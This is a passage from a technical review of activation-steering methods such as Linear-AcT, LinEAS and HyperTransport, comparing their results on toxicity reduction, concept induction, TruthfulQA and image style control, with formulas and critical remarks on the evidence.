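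The measured size of the effect also depends on how toxicity is judged. When Rodríguez and colleagues used Llama3-8B-instruct as the judge, it classified 13.42% of the unsteered Gemma2-2B continuations as toxic and 4.14% after Linear-AcT, a reduction by a factor of 3.2 instead of 7.5. For Llama3-8B, Linear-AcT lowered the share from 15.00% to 6.68%, and ITI lowered it slightly more, to 6.53%.

A model could also lower its toxicity by writing the same harmless sentence every time. To check for this, Rodríguez and colleagues computed Self-BLEU, which measures how much the texts in a set share word sequences and reaches 1 when they are identical. It was 0.130 without steering, 0.134 with Linear-AcT, 0.140 with Mean-AcT and 0.144 with ITI, so the texts remained almost as varied as before. They became harder to predict, with Mistral-7B's perplexity on the generated text rising from 6.68 to 7.99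 when Linear-AcT was applied to Gemma2-2B. Some of that increase may be harmless, since a polite continuation of an abusive sentence is less predictable than an abusive one.

AcT has a clearer advantage over ITI when the chosen layer is less suitable for steering. On Gemma2-2B, ITI left 3.08% toxicity at the normalisation layers, compared with 0.56% for Linear-AcT. At the feedforward layers, ITI left 4.50%, which is worse than no steering, and Linear-AcT left 1.30%. ITI did better at the attention layers, where it left 0.74% compared with 0.90% for Linear-AcT, but it raised perplexity by 0.92 there and Linear-AcT by only 0.23.

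AcT also worked poorly on Llama3-8B's feedforward layers. With Linear-AcT, toxicity was 2.23% and MMLU fell by 3.4 points. With Mean-AcT, toxicity was 2.10% and MMLU fell by 4.6 points. These layers are also an exception to the claim that AcT works best at full strength (λ = 1), since the best strengths within the perplexity limit were 0.8 for Linear-AcT and 0.9 for Mean-AcT. Linear-AcT raised perplexity by 0.99 at 0.8, so full strength would almost certainly have exceeded the limit.

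### Concepts

For the second task, Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma2-2B towards seven concepts: football, cloud, baby, church, book, flower and balloon. They generated 500 sentences at each strength. They then gave Llama3-8B-instruct a dictionary definition of the concept and used it to classify whether each sentence referred to that concept.

At its best strength (λ), which was close to 1, Linear-AcT put the concept into a median of 87% of sentences, with a perplexity of 8.5 measured with Mistral-7B. ITI did about as well at its best strength. Linear-AcT's advantage was that λ = 1 needed no tuning, while ITI's best strength was about 5 for this task and 8 for toxicity on the same layers.

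The examples for "flower" show how Linear-AcT changes a text as the strength increases:

| Strength λ | Continuation of "Once upon a time" |
|---|---|
| 0 | "there was an old man who lived in the forest", alone, gathering mushrooms to eat |
| 0.5 | the old man has no children and decides "to grow some flowers for himself instead of having them on his own body" |
| 1 | "there was an egg-shaped seed that grew into the first true leaves", followed by facts about sepals and petals |

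At half strength, the text is still a fairy tale and mentions flowers, a little awkwardly. At full strength (λ = 1), it explains botany instead of telling the story. The published examples for football and cloud also drift towards encyclopedia prose at full strength. The judge looked only for the concept, so the 87% doesn't measure how often the model was still telling a story.

The examples show why a fixed strength is risky for ITI. At λ = 10, the football text was still mostly readable, but the cloud text broke down into repeated syllables.

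### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The multiple-choice version measures the probability the model assigns to each answer, without having it write any text. MC1 is the share of questions where the single correct answer is the most likely, and MC2 is the share of probability that the model assigns to all the true answers together. Rodríguez and colleagues put the same six example questions and answers before every question. One example is about the square root of a banana, and the answer given is "I have no comment."

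The researchers left AcT at λ = 1. For ITI and activation addition, they chose the settings with the highest MC1 score among those that kept the MMLU score within 0.1 points of AcT's.

| Method | MC1, Gemma2-2B | MC2 | MC1, Llama3-8B | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 21.05% | 32.80% | 25.46% | 40.27% |
| Activation addition | 23.01% | 34.76% | 26.19% | 40.88% |
| AURA | 21.20% | 32.88% | 25.34% | 40.47% |
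| ITI | 24.53% | 37.06% | 30.11% | 45.41% |
| Mean-AcT | 25.07% | 38.68% | 32.88% | 48.23% |
| Linear-AcT | 26.00% | 40.17% | 33.22% | 48.69% |

Linear-AcT raised MC1 scores by 5 points on Gemma2-2B and almost 8 on Llama3-8B, and lowered MMLU scores by 1.6 and 0.6 points. It beat ITI on MC1 by 1.5 and 3.1 points, more than the variation between runs. Both steered models still chose a false answer to about two thirds of the questions or more. MC1 tests whether a model picks the true answer from a list, and a model that does so may not write that answer when asked an open question.

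These gains came from steering all the normalisation layers, including those before the attention heads and the feedforward network. When Rodríguez and colleagues steered only Gemma2-2B's attention layers, its feedforward layers or the normalisation layers after each of them, Linear-AcT scored between 21.7% and 22.5%, barely above the unsteered model. ITI scored between 23.2% and 24.5% on the same layers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AcT, because ITI could gain truthfulness at the expense of MMLU, while AcT stayed at λ = 1 and lost at most 0.7 points. Still, it shows that full transport can be a weak intervention. Steering Llama3-8B's feedforward layers was again a poor choice, since Linear-AcT gained 1 point of MC1 there and lost more than 4 on MMLU.

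### What the scaling adds to a mean shift

Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT differ only in the scaling ω, so comparing them tests the main argument for using more than a mean shift. For toxicity, the scaling made almost no difference. Across the five combinations of model and layer type, the two maps' results never differed by more than 0.16 percentage points, and neither map was consistently better.

Linear-AcT also raised the Wikipedia perplexity more than Mean-AcT did in four of the five cases and equally in the fifth. At Gemma2-2B's feedforward layers, for example, the increase was 0.92 with Linear-AcT and 0.35 with Mean-AcT. One would expect Linear-AcT to do less damage, since the argument for its scaling was that a mean shift pushes activations out of their usual range.

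One reason may be what the maps do to text that was never toxic, such as Wikipedia. Take an activation that already sits at the non-toxic mean, m_b. A mean shift moves it past the target by m_b − m_a. Linear-AcT moves it to

T(m_b) = ωm_b + β = m_b + ω(m_b − m_a),

which is further past the target if ω is greater than 1. Rodríguez and colleagues expect the source to be the narrower distribution when removing a concept, and ω is then usually greater than 1. The transport support helps only if m_b lies outside the range seen in toxic text. The argument for scaling is about source activations, while a steered model applies its maps to everything.

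The scaling helped a little on TruthfulQA. Linear-AcT scored 0.9 MC1 points higher than Mean-AcT on Gemma2-2B and 0.3 points higher on Llama3-8B, though the Llama3-8B difference is smaller than Mean-AcT's variation between runs. On Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT also scored 0.3 points lower on MMLU, so part of its gain may come from steering more strongly.

Linear-AcT's remaining advantage is that its best strength is easier to predict. In the concept experiment, it worked best near λ = 1, while a user would have had to find Mean-AcT's best value, 2.5, by trial. But Mean-AcT's best toxicity and truthfulness results were also at λ = 1, so the evidence for this advantage comes from one experiment on one model.

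Later work also suggests that a mean shift can compete when its strength is tuned. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) compared CAA with LinEAS, whose maps have the same affine form as Linear-AcT's but are trained jointly. They fitted both on 32 examples per set and measured toxicity on Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a harder set of prompts. For each method, they kept the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU by at most 3%. CAA left less toxicity than LinEAS on Gemma2-2B (4.51% against 6.50%) and Qwen2.5-7B (14.19% against 15.57%), but more on Qwen2.5-1.5B (13.67% against 9.78%). This is only indirect evidence about Linear-AcT, and they steered the attention outputs, which aren't LinEAS's best layers on Gemma2-2B.

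Where a shift is applied can matter far more than whether it is combined with a scaling. In their 2025 paper on LinEAS, Rodríguez and colleagues applied CAA at full strength to the residual stream after every block of Gemma2-2B. MMLU fell from 53.0% to 26.9%, close to guessing, with 32 examples per set, and to 46.4% with 1,024. Mean-AcT, which like CAA adds a difference of means, had lost only 1.5 points when applied at the normalisation layers.

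### Linear-AcT as a baseline in later papers

In the same 2025 paper, Rodríguez and colleagues reran Linear-AcT on four models with far fewer examples than before. They steered the attention outputs at λ = 1 and again used 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | Unsteered | 32 examples per set | 1,024 examples per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 4.00% | 1.60% | 1.07% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00% | 1.50% | 0.95% |
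| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30% | 2.23% | 1.42% |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92% | 2.25% | 1.65% |

With 1,024 examples, Gemma2-2B's score is close to the 0.90% reported in 2024 for the same kind of layer. With only 32 examples, Linear-AcT still removed between 43% and 60% of the toxicity, and MMLU scores fell by less than a point on every model. The caption for the 1,024-example results gives 0.68% for Gemma2-2B and describes Linear-AcT as struggling on the other models, but the scores above it support neither claim. On TET, about half of the toxic continuations remained even with 1,024 examples.

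In this rerun, ITI did better than Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B, with 0.30% toxicity from 1,024 examples, but worse on the other three models. Its best overall strength was 0.5, compared with 8 on Gemma2-2B's attention layers in 2024. Such a large change in a supposedly similar setting supports the complaint that ITI's strength is hard to choose.

The advice to steer normalisation layers didn't carry over to other models. With 32 examples, Rodríguez and colleagues found that Linear-AcT at these layers reduced Gemma2-2B's toxicity to 1.35% but increased DeepSeek-7B's from 4.30% to 5.62%. On Qwen-1.5B, it made almost no difference on RealToxicityPrompts and increased toxicity on TET from 23.1% to 25.5%. This may be partly because the team selected layers by name, and the same name refers to layers that do different things in different models. In Gemma2-2B, a "post-attention" normalisation layer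 rescales the output of the attention heads before the model adds it to the residual stream. In Qwen and DeepSeek models, the layer with that name rescales the whole residual stream before it enters the feedforward network.

A rerun by a separate group is more informative, because the group was proposing a competing method and had no reason to favor AcT. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, from the National University of Singapore, reports that Linear-AcT reduced toxicity from 2.93% to 0.67% on Gemma2-2B, from 4.80% to 1.93% on Llama3-8B and from 3.43% to 1.80% on Qwen2.5-7B. MMLU fell by 1.3, 0.9 and 0.6 points. Toxicity fell by factors of 4.4, 2.5 and 1.9, well short of the original 2024 factors of 7.5 on Gemma2-2B and 4.3 on Llama3-8B. The Gemma2-2B factor is smaller mostly because the unsteered model was less toxic in the rerun; the steered scores are nearly the same.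 On Llama3-8B, Linear-AcT left somewhat more toxicity than in the original experiment.

Inducing a single concept still worked with fewer examples. In the LinEAS paper, Rodríguez and colleagues fitted Linear-AcT on 50 sentences instead of 700 for each of five concepts, and a judge model found the concept in 82% of the texts on average. The small drop from 87% in 2024 means little, because the judge was a different model and football was the only concept tested both times.

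But when they applied the maps for two concepts one after the other, a given concept appeared in only 17% of the texts, and both together in 1.3%. For elephants and fishing, the judge found both in 2 of 200 texts, and both of those had broken down into repeated fragments about water. The combined map is

T₂(T₁(a)) = ω₂ω₁a + ω₂β₁ + β₂,

so the second map rescales the shift made by the first. Its ω₂ and β₂ also come from neutral text, while the activations it now receives already look like text about elephants.

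## Training the maps of all layers together

Linear-AcT fits each map using only the layer it acts on. Sequential fitting lets a map correct for the maps before it, but no map accounts for the layers after it, even if it makes their activations impossible to correct.

For example, suppose that one layer has two activations, x and y, and the next layer adds them to get z = x + y. On two source inputs, (x, y) is (−1, 1) and (1, −1). On two target inputs, it is (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Linear-AcT leaves x and y unchanged, because each takes the values −1 and 1 in both sets. But z is then 0 on both source inputs, while the target values are −2 and 2, and no affine map can turn two equal values into two different ones. If the first layer's map had multiplied x by 0.9, its own fit would have been slightly worse, but z would have been 0.1 and −0.1. The second layer's map could then have multiplied these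 values by 20 to get 2 and −2.

LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering) can make this kind of trade-off. It uses the same affine maps as Linear-AcT but trains them all at once, by gradient descent on a loss that sums the mismatches across all steered layers. Rodríguez and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint and presented a later version, *LinEAS*, at NeurIPS that year. The experimental results below are from the preprint, and the figures in the NeurIPS version may differ slightly.

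### One training step

Before training, LinEAS runs the target inputs through the untouched model and stores their activations. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Run a batch of n source inputs through the model with all the current maps in place.
2. For every steered activation, sort the n source values and the n stored target values, and pair them by rank.
3. Add up the squared Wasserstein distances over all activations and layers.
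4. Backpropagate this sum through the model, and change only the ω and β of each map.

The loss is

C = Σ_ℓ Σ_j W₂²(U_ℓj, V_ℓj) = Σ_ℓ Σ_j (1/n) Σᵢ (u₍ᵢ₎ − v₍ᵢ₎)²,

where ℓ runs over the layers and j over the activations in a layer. U_ℓj and V_ℓj are the steered source values and the target values of one activation, and u₍ᵢ₎ and v₍ᵢ₎ are their i-th smallest members.

Take the earlier example with source values 1, 2, 3 and target values 4, 6, 8, and start from a map that does nothing (ω = 1, β = 0). The loss is (9 + 16 + 25)/3 ≈ 16.7. Its derivatives are

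∂C/∂β = (2/3)(−3 − 4 − 5) = −8,

∂C/∂ω = (2/3)(−3·1 − 4·2 − 5·3) ≈ −17.3.

With a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes β to 0.8 and ω to 2.73. The values become 3.5, 6.3 and 9, and the loss falls to 0.43. More steps bring the map towards 2a + 2, the same map Linear-AcT finds. For a single layer, the two methods have the same optimum, at least among maps with a positive scaling. With more layers they differ, because the derivative for an early map also includes that map's effect on the mismatch at every later layer. There is then no formula for the best ω and β, so LinEAS takes minutes to train, compared with seconds for Linear-AcT.

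For toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 along a cosine curve. With 32 examples per set, every batch contained all of them. For larger sets, the batch size affects the result. In the documentation of their code, Rodriguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) recommend at least four inputs per batch if possible. With one input there is nothing to sort, so training drives ω towards 0, as it would if Linear-AcT were fitted without sorting. Small batches also shrink ω, but less. For a single layer with Gaussian activations and fresh random batches from both sets, ω would settle at about 57% of its correct value with four inputs per batch and 92% with 32.

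As in Linear-AcT, the loss compares activations one at a time. Training can still capture some relations between them, because a wrong correlation in one layer can produce a wrong distribution in the next, as with z above. The target inputs never pass through the maps, so the loss doesn't measure what the maps do to inputs that need no correction. A map could therefore push the activations of non-toxic text well past the target without raising the loss.

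### What joint training gains

Rodríguez and colleagues compared the two methods on the same layers, using the same 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. Each score is the share of continuations on RealToxicityPrompts that were toxic.

| Model | Unsteered | Normalisation, Linear-AcT | Normalisation, LinEAS | Attention, Linear-AcT | Attention, LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 4.00% | 1.35% | 0.73% | 1.60% | 2.10% |
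| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30% | 5.62% | 2.30% | 2.23% | 2.30% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00% | 2.75% | 1.07% | 1.50% | 1.50% |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92% | 2.77% | 1.88% | 2.25% | 2.00% |

At the normalisation layers, LinEAS left less toxicity than Linear-AcT on all four models and kept MMLU scores 0.7 to 2.3 points higher. It reduced toxicity on DeepSeek-7B, where Linear-AcT had increased it. At the attention outputs, the two methods differed little. On prompts from the harder TET set, LinEAS left less toxicity on three of the four models, but its MMLU scores were lower on those three.

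Users can choose the layers, so a fairer comparison uses each method's best ones. Rodríguez and colleagues found that these were the normalisation layers for LinEAS and the attention outputs for Linear-AcT. With 32 examples, LinEAS did better on three models and about the same on DeepSeek-7B. With 1,024 examples, the differences were smaller than Linear-AcT's variation between runs. On TET with 1,024 examples, LinEAS was clearly better only on Gemma2-2B (3.46% against 6.08%), and Linear-AcT was slightly better on the other three models.

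The results on TruthfulQA also depended on the number of examples. With 32 examples, Linear-AcT lowered the MMLU score from 74.3% to 59.2% on Qwen-7B, and to about 32% on Qwen-1.5B and 28% on Gemma2-2B, not far above guessing. LinEAS lowered MMLU by less than a point on each model and raised MC1 by 2 to 3 points. With 1,024 examples, Linear-AcT no longer caused such large drops in MMLU, and its MC1 score was higher than that of LinEAS on all three models, for example 42.6% against 39.6% on Qwen-7B. The MC1 scores of LinEAS fell slightly with the extra examples.

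The two methods steered different layers on TruthfulQA, which makes their results harder to compare: Linear-AcT steered all the normalisation layers, and LinEAS only those with "post" in their names. Still, the results on both tasks suggest that joint training helps most when examples are scarce. Estimation errors that build up from layer to layer could explain this. Linear-AcT estimates ω and β at each layer from the few examples and doesn't revise them, while LinEAS can adjust an early map if its errors affect later layers.

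### Switching off most of the maps

By default, LinEAS changes nearly every activation in the chosen layers. To make it leave more of them alone, Rodríguez and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, which becomes C + γR, with

R = μ₁ Σ_ℓ (‖ω_ℓ − 1‖₁ + ‖β_ℓ‖₁) + μ_G Σ_ℓ √d_ℓ (‖ω_ℓ − 1‖₂ + ‖β_ℓ‖₂).

Here ω_ℓ and β_ℓ are the vectors of all scalings and shifts in layer ℓ, d_ℓ is the number of activations in the layer, and μ₁ and μ_G set the weights of the two parts. The 1-norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and penalising it pushes individual scalings to 1 and shifts to 0. The 2-norm ‖·‖₂ is the length of the vector, and penalising it can switch off the map of an entire layer. The factor √d_ℓ keeps the two parts comparable because it makes them equal, before weighting, when all d_ℓ entries have the same absolute value.

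Gradient descent alone would rarely make a parameter exactly 1 or 0, because it tends to keep stepping back and forth across the point where the penalty has its kink. LinEAS therefore follows each gradient step with a proximal update. For the first part of the penalty, this update replaces every z, which stands for an entry of ω_ℓ − 1 or β_ℓ, with

S_τ(z) = sign(z) · max(|z| − τ, 0).

Any value within τ of zero becomes zero, and every other value moves τ closer to zero. For a scaling, the value is its difference from 1, so if τ = 0.01, a scaling of 1.006 returns to 1 and a scaling of 1.2 becomes 1.19. For the second part, the update multiplies the layer's vector by max(1 − τ/‖z‖₂, 0), so if the vector's length is at most τ, all of its entries become zero. An activation with a scaling of 1 and a shift of 0 is left unchanged by its map. The map can start changing it again if a later gradient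 step moves the scaling or shift by more than τ.

The preprint's algorithm uses the thresholds γμ₁ and γμ_G. The standard proximal update would also multiply both by the learning rate, and the second by √d_ℓ, which is 48 for a layer of 2,304 activations. The right γ for a reimplementation will probably depend on whether it includes these factors.

The update also shrinks the maps it keeps. A common remedy is to train these maps a little longer without the penalty, but Rodríguez and colleagues saw no improvement from this and left it out.

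The sparsity penalty was tested on Qwen-7B by raising its weight γ from 0 to 0.1, with 32 sentences per set and three random seeds. After 1,000 steps, LinEAS could steer only about 1% of the activations, roughly 1,000 out of 100,000, without losing its effect on toxicity. Perplexity on Wikipedia fell and the MMLU score rose as fewer activations were steered. There was little loss on MMLU to recover, since LinEAS without the penalty had lowered Qwen-7B's score by only 0.7 points. With 1,024 sentences, steering between 1% and 5% of the activations was enough.

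The sweep covers a single model, and the toxicity scores in the table above come from LinEAS without any penalty. But the result fits the concern about inputs that need no correction. The penalty is the only part of the loss that discourages unnecessary changes, and a map that leaves activations unchanged can't harm non-toxic text.

The number of training steps also mattered. With 32 sentences, 100 steps reduced toxicity only mildly and 10,000 gradually damaged the model's utility. Rodríguez and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting. With 1,024 sentences, 10,000 steps worked and 30,000 could do harm. If the maps were only memorising the examples, having 32 times as many sentences would probably delay the damage for longer than this. In batches of 32, 30,000 steps go through the larger set about 940 times, fewer than the 1,000 passes that worked well with the smaller one. Perhaps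 part of the damage comes from the loss itself, which falls with any change that improves the match, however extreme. In the example with x and y, the loss approaches zero as the first scaling approaches 1 and the second grows without limit. A scaling that large would also amplify every small difference between new inputs.

The penalty also gives some idea of where a concept is easiest to steer. On Gemma2-2B, Rodríguez and colleagues trained sparse maps for five concepts and found that the remaining maps clustered in the same layers for each concept. These were layers 14 to 16 when the penalty favoured a few activations per layer, and layers 5, 8 and 9 when it favoured a few densely steered layers. In the preprint's abstract, they say the penalty can select both layers and neurons, while the abstract of *LinEAS* mentions only neurons.

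The maps seem to reflect some of the meaning of their concepts. Across 83 pairs of concepts that people had rated for similarity, more similar concepts tended to have more similar maps, and a suitable penalty strengthened this correlation.

### Two concepts at once

Linear-AcT failed most clearly when composing two maps. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) still describes systematic evaluation of this kind of control, over several attributes, as limited.

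Rodríguez and colleagues used the concepts day, night, elephant, football and fishing. For each concept, a larger model, Gemma2-27B, wrote 50 target sentences. Another 50 sentences about general situations served as the source set for all five. They trained a separate set of maps for each concept, then applied two sets in turn, T₂(T₁(a)), at every steered layer of Gemma2-2B. For each combination, the steered model continued "Once upon a time" 200 times, and Qwen-7B-Instruct judged which concepts appeared.

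They also tried prompting, by asking the unsteered model to include both concepts in its continuation.

| Method | One map: its concept appears | Two maps: a given concept appears | Two maps: both appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-AcT | 82% | 17% | 1.3% |
| LinEAS | 73% | 52% | 16% without the penalty, 19% with it |
| Prompting | – | 39% | 17% |

Linear-AcT was better at inducing a single concept, but LinEAS did much better when the maps were combined. For elephants and fishing, 25 of the 200 LinEAS texts contained both concepts, compared with 2 for Linear-AcT. In one, a man fishing in a river offers a drink to a thirsty baby elephant. Some of Linear-AcT's compositions broke down into fragments, but its published texts for night and football are mostly readable.

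Even with LinEAS, about one in five texts contained both concepts. If the concepts appeared independently, each in 52% of texts, both would appear in about 27%. The actual figure is lower, so the maps still seem to compete, though some competition is natural for a pair like day and night.

The narrow lead over prompting is weak evidence that steering is better. The 19% comes from the best of the four penalty settings that Rodríguez and colleagues tried, and LinEAS without a penalty scored slightly below prompting. Prompting was also at a disadvantage because the pretrained Gemma2-2B was not trained to follow instructions. A chat model would probably be much better at mentioning an elephant and a fishing rod in the same story.

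Rodríguez and colleagues expected sparsity to help here, since two maps that act on different activations can't interfere directly. It helped a little, raising the joint score from 16% to 19%, but most of the gain over Linear-AcT came from joint training alone. LinEAS may do better because it steers more gently, which would also explain its lower score on single concepts. Composing two Linear-AcT maps at a strength below 1 would be a simple test.

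## Steering image generators and diffusion language models

The formulas for ω and β are the same for text and image activations, so Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) were able to use Linear-AcT on two image generators, SDXL and FLUX, with almost no changes. But each map has to work for every position in the image and, in most generators, for several denoising steps.

### One map per channel

In image models, an activation with its values at all positions is called a channel. A layer with 1,280 channels and a grid of 32 by 32 positions produces about 1.3 million numbers, but Linear-AcT needs only 1,280 maps for it. Rodríguez and colleagues fit each map to the channel's averages over the grid. When the model generates a picture, they apply the map of channel c at every position (x, y):

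T(a_cxy) = ω_c a_cxy + β_c.

In SDXL, they steer all the normalisation layers of the UNet. FLUX's first blocks process text and image tokens in two separate streams that exchange information through attention, and its later blocks process them as one sequence. Steering the outputs of all blocks had the strongest effect, but steering the blocks closest to the final output tended to spoil the pictures. They therefore steer all of the two-stream blocks and only the first 15 of the later blocks. They use fast versions of both generators that denoise in four steps.

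They adapted ITI in the same way, by training its classifier on the averages and adding its shift at every position. They left out activation addition because they considered it inapplicable to images, and AURA because it produced noisy pictures.

### Adding a style

A prompt can give a picture a style, but it is hard to ask for slightly more or less of that style. SDXL's guidance setting controls how closely a picture follows its prompt, but at low values the picture loses most of its content. Rodríguez and colleagues wanted to see whether λ would work better.

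A separate map was fitted for each of six styles (anime, art nouveau, cyberpunk, impressionism, sketch and watercolour), using 2,048 captions with and without style words. Images were then generated for 512 other captions that didn't mention a style, and CLIP was used to check which images showed the intended style.

On SDXL, Linear-AcT at λ = 1 raised the share of images showing the style from about 12% to about 95%, and the images kept about 80% of their CLIP similarity to the original prompt. CLIP gives even an unrelated image and text some similarity, so this doesn't mean that 80% of the content survived. Part of the loss may come from the style words used to fit the map, some of which describe subjects. The words for cyberpunk include androids and rain-soaked streets, and those for impressionism include water lilies and haystacks, so the map probably adds some of these subjects along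 with the style.

ITI also scored well, but its highest style scores came at strength 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX. In the published examples at these strengths, it often exaggerated the style and distorted the content on SDXL, and it failed to produce cyberpunk or anime on FLUX. The comparison may be a little unfair, because a lower strength might have produced better SDXL pictures with a slightly weaker style.

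AcT had its highest style score at λ = 1 on both generators. Rodríguez and colleagues take this as support for the theory, but the published images for AcT stop at λ = 1, and a score that was still rising there would look the same. On FLUX, λ = 1 was sometimes too weak. One picture of a cat barely changed when steered towards sketch or watercolour, and one of a truck barely changed when steered towards impressionism or watercolour.

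The scaling ω seems to help more here than it did against toxicity, but the evidence is only a few selected SDXL pictures. Mean-AcT failed to produce art nouveau for a plane on a lake, and it failed to produce both art nouveau and impressionism for a fire engine. Linear-AcT succeeded with the plane in every style.

### Removing a named object

Image generators often draw objects that users ask them to leave out. If someone asks for a plate of food and adds that a pink elephant is missing, SDXL may draw the elephant next to the plate. Users can list unwanted objects in a separate negative prompt, but Rodríguez and colleagues show cases where SDXL draws them anyway.

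They tried to remove pink elephants, gorillas and white bears. The source set was again 2,048 captions, this time with phrases such as "featuring a pink elephant", and the target set was the same captions without them. For the test, they added phrases such as "without a pink elephant" to 512 other captions. They had fitted the maps without any negated phrases, so the maps could only work if the generators process "without a pink elephant" much like "with a pink elephant".

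On SDXL, both Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT removed the objects at full strength (λ = 1), although this sometimes changed other parts of the picture. ITI needed a strength of 4 to make the objects rarer, which often removed the rest of the scene too. In one set of examples at this strength, the gorilla remained, and the picture meant to exclude a pink elephant was blurred.

FLUX was harder for AcT. Linear-AcT left the white bear in three of the four published scenes and a gorilla in one, though two of these scenes were included specifically to show failures. ITI removed the objects from the same scenes at a strength of 5. So ITI clearly failed at this task on SDXL but less clearly on FLUX, where its main problem was damage to the rest of the picture.

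### LinEAS on a one-step generator

LinEAS trains its maps by backpropagating through the whole model, which is simplest if the generator runs only once per image. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore used DMD2 in the LinEAS preprint, a diffusion model that can produce an image in a single step. They trained maps for five styles with 32 examples per set and compared them with Linear-AcT.

Images steered with LinEAS and Linear-AcT scored almost the same on automatic measures. Their CLIP similarity to the style description was 0.30 and 0.29 respectively, and they stayed about equally close to the unsteered images. However, when ten participants each compared pictures for 20 prompts in five styles, they preferred LinEAS in 63.3% of the 1,000 choices, Linear-AcT in 24.4% and ITI in 12.4%.

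The question was which image best blended prompt and style "while remaining faithful to the untouched output", so it favored gentle steering. LinEAS may have steered more gently than intended because it was trained in batches of four, and small batches shrink the scalings.

### Predicting the maps from a description

With all of these methods, every new concept needs its own fit. Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransport*, instead train a small network that reads a description of a concept and predicts its maps in a fraction of a second. Such a network, whose outputs are parameters for another network, is a hypernetwork. It works as follows:

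1. CLIP turns one or more sentences about the concept into vectors, which are then averaged.
2. An adapter reduces the average to 256 numbers.
3. The hypernetwork combines them with another 256 numbers that specify which parameters to predict. For DMD2, which has 256 steered normalisation layers, there are 512 of these codes, presumably one for the ω and one for the β of each layer.
4. A few further layers turn the combined 512 numbers into the scalings or shifts for every channel of the chosen layer.
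5. The generator runs with all the predicted maps in place, at a strength λ between 0 and 1.

For DMD2, the hypernetwork has 5.9 million parameters. To train it, Maiorca and colleagues pick a concept and use some of its sentences as the description. They run neutral prompts through the generator with the predicted maps applied, run other sentences about the concept through the unsteered generator, and compare the two sets of activations. The loss sums Wasserstein distances over all activations, as in LinEAS, and backpropagation updates only the hypernetwork.

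They use W₁ where LinEAS uses the square of W₂, and say that W₁ worked better. Their comparison shows more of a trade-off. On DMD2, W₁ raised similarity to the concept from 0.271 to 0.280 but lowered similarity to the original prompt from 0.437 to 0.416.

The data consist of 777 concepts, such as artists, historical periods and colour treatments, with 32 image prompts for each. Maiorca and colleagues trained on 610 of the concepts and tested on the other 167. The other steering methods had an advantage because they were fitted separately to each test concept. All of them ran at λ = 1 on two one-step generators, DMD2 and Nitro-1-PixArt. The scores are CLIP similarities.

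| Method | DMD2, original prompt | DMD2, concept | Nitro, original prompt | Nitro, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.467 | 0.204 | 0.440 | 0.213 |
| CAA | 0.285 | 0.275 | 0.334 | 0.254 |
| ITI | 0.305 | 0.275 | 0.279 | 0.254 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.355 | 0.322 | 0.391 | 0.265 |
| LinEAS | 0.431 | 0.278 | 0.398 | 0.264 |
| HyperTransport | 0.416 | 0.280 | 0.390 | 0.266 |
| Prompting | 0.446 | 0.262 | 0.416 | 0.261 |

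In the first row, unsteered DMD2 images have a similarity of 0.467 to their own prompts and 0.204 to concepts that nobody asked for. An image unrelated to its prompt would therefore still score roughly 44% of the 0.467.

HyperTransport came close to LinEAS on both generators without having seen the concepts in training. Linear-AcT had the highest concept score on DMD2 but kept much less of the original content than LinEAS or HyperTransport. This doesn't fit well with the LinEAS preprint, where Linear-AcT and LinEAS had nearly equal scores on the same generator. The difference may come from the data. The preprint used the same captions with and without style words, while the sentences for a HyperTransport concept also differ from the neutral ones in subject. A comparison at several strengths would be more informative, because Linear-AcT at a lower λ might keep as much content as LinEAS and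 still show more of the concept.

Maiorca and colleagues find the best strength for HyperTransport by averaging the two similarities, and the average is highest at λ = 1. By the same average, prompting beats HyperTransport on both generators in the table, 0.354 to 0.348 on DMD2 and 0.339 to 0.328 on Nitro-1-PixArt. These gaps are small, and CLIP scores don't always match what people see, which is why the researchers also asked human judges.

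The 19 judges first decided whether single images were faithful to their prompts, ignoring the style. They accepted 54.7% of the images made by prompting and 41.8% of those made by HyperTransport. They then saw pairs of images and were asked which showed the concept better. Of 285 answers, 95 favoured HyperTransport, 40 favoured prompting and 150 were "both" or "none". The reported 70% preference for HyperTransport therefore counts only the 135 answers that favoured one method. Counting each tie as half a vote for each method lowers it to 59.6%.

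A vision-language model, InternVL2.5-26B, judged many more pairs, with similar results. It chose HyperTransport in 69.5% of decided cases on DMD2 and 63.0% on Nitro-1-PixArt, but rated prompting as more faithful by about 12 percentage points. HyperTransport thus seems to produce a stronger style than prompting but preserve the content less well.

The "unseen" concepts are new members of familiar categories. For example, Caravaggio is a test concept, and the training set probably includes similar painters or movements. The hypernetwork's performance on a new concept also depends on the concept's position in the encoder's embedding space. With CLIP encoders, the concept score on DMD2 fell from about 0.288 for training concepts to about 0.270 for test concepts. With MiniLM, a text-only encoder, it fell from 0.282 to 0.251.

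When users provide only one sentence instead of 32, HyperTransport's concept score on DMD2 drops from 0.280 to 0.251, and the similarity to the original prompt rises from 0.416 to 0.441. Both one-sentence scores are slightly below those of prompting.

Because CLIP places images and texts in the same space, a user can give HyperTransport a picture instead of a sentence, which is useful for styles that are easier to show than to describe. Maiorca and colleagues tested this with a hypernetwork trained only on text. With reference images, it scored 0.402 for the original prompt and 0.283 for the concept, almost the same as with sentences.

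The reverse, training a hypernetwork on images and then giving it sentences, didn't work. It scored 0.351 for the concept, higher than any method in the table, but only 0.237 for the original prompt. That is close to the score of an unrelated text, so the outputs must have lost most of the requested content.

### One map for every position and every step

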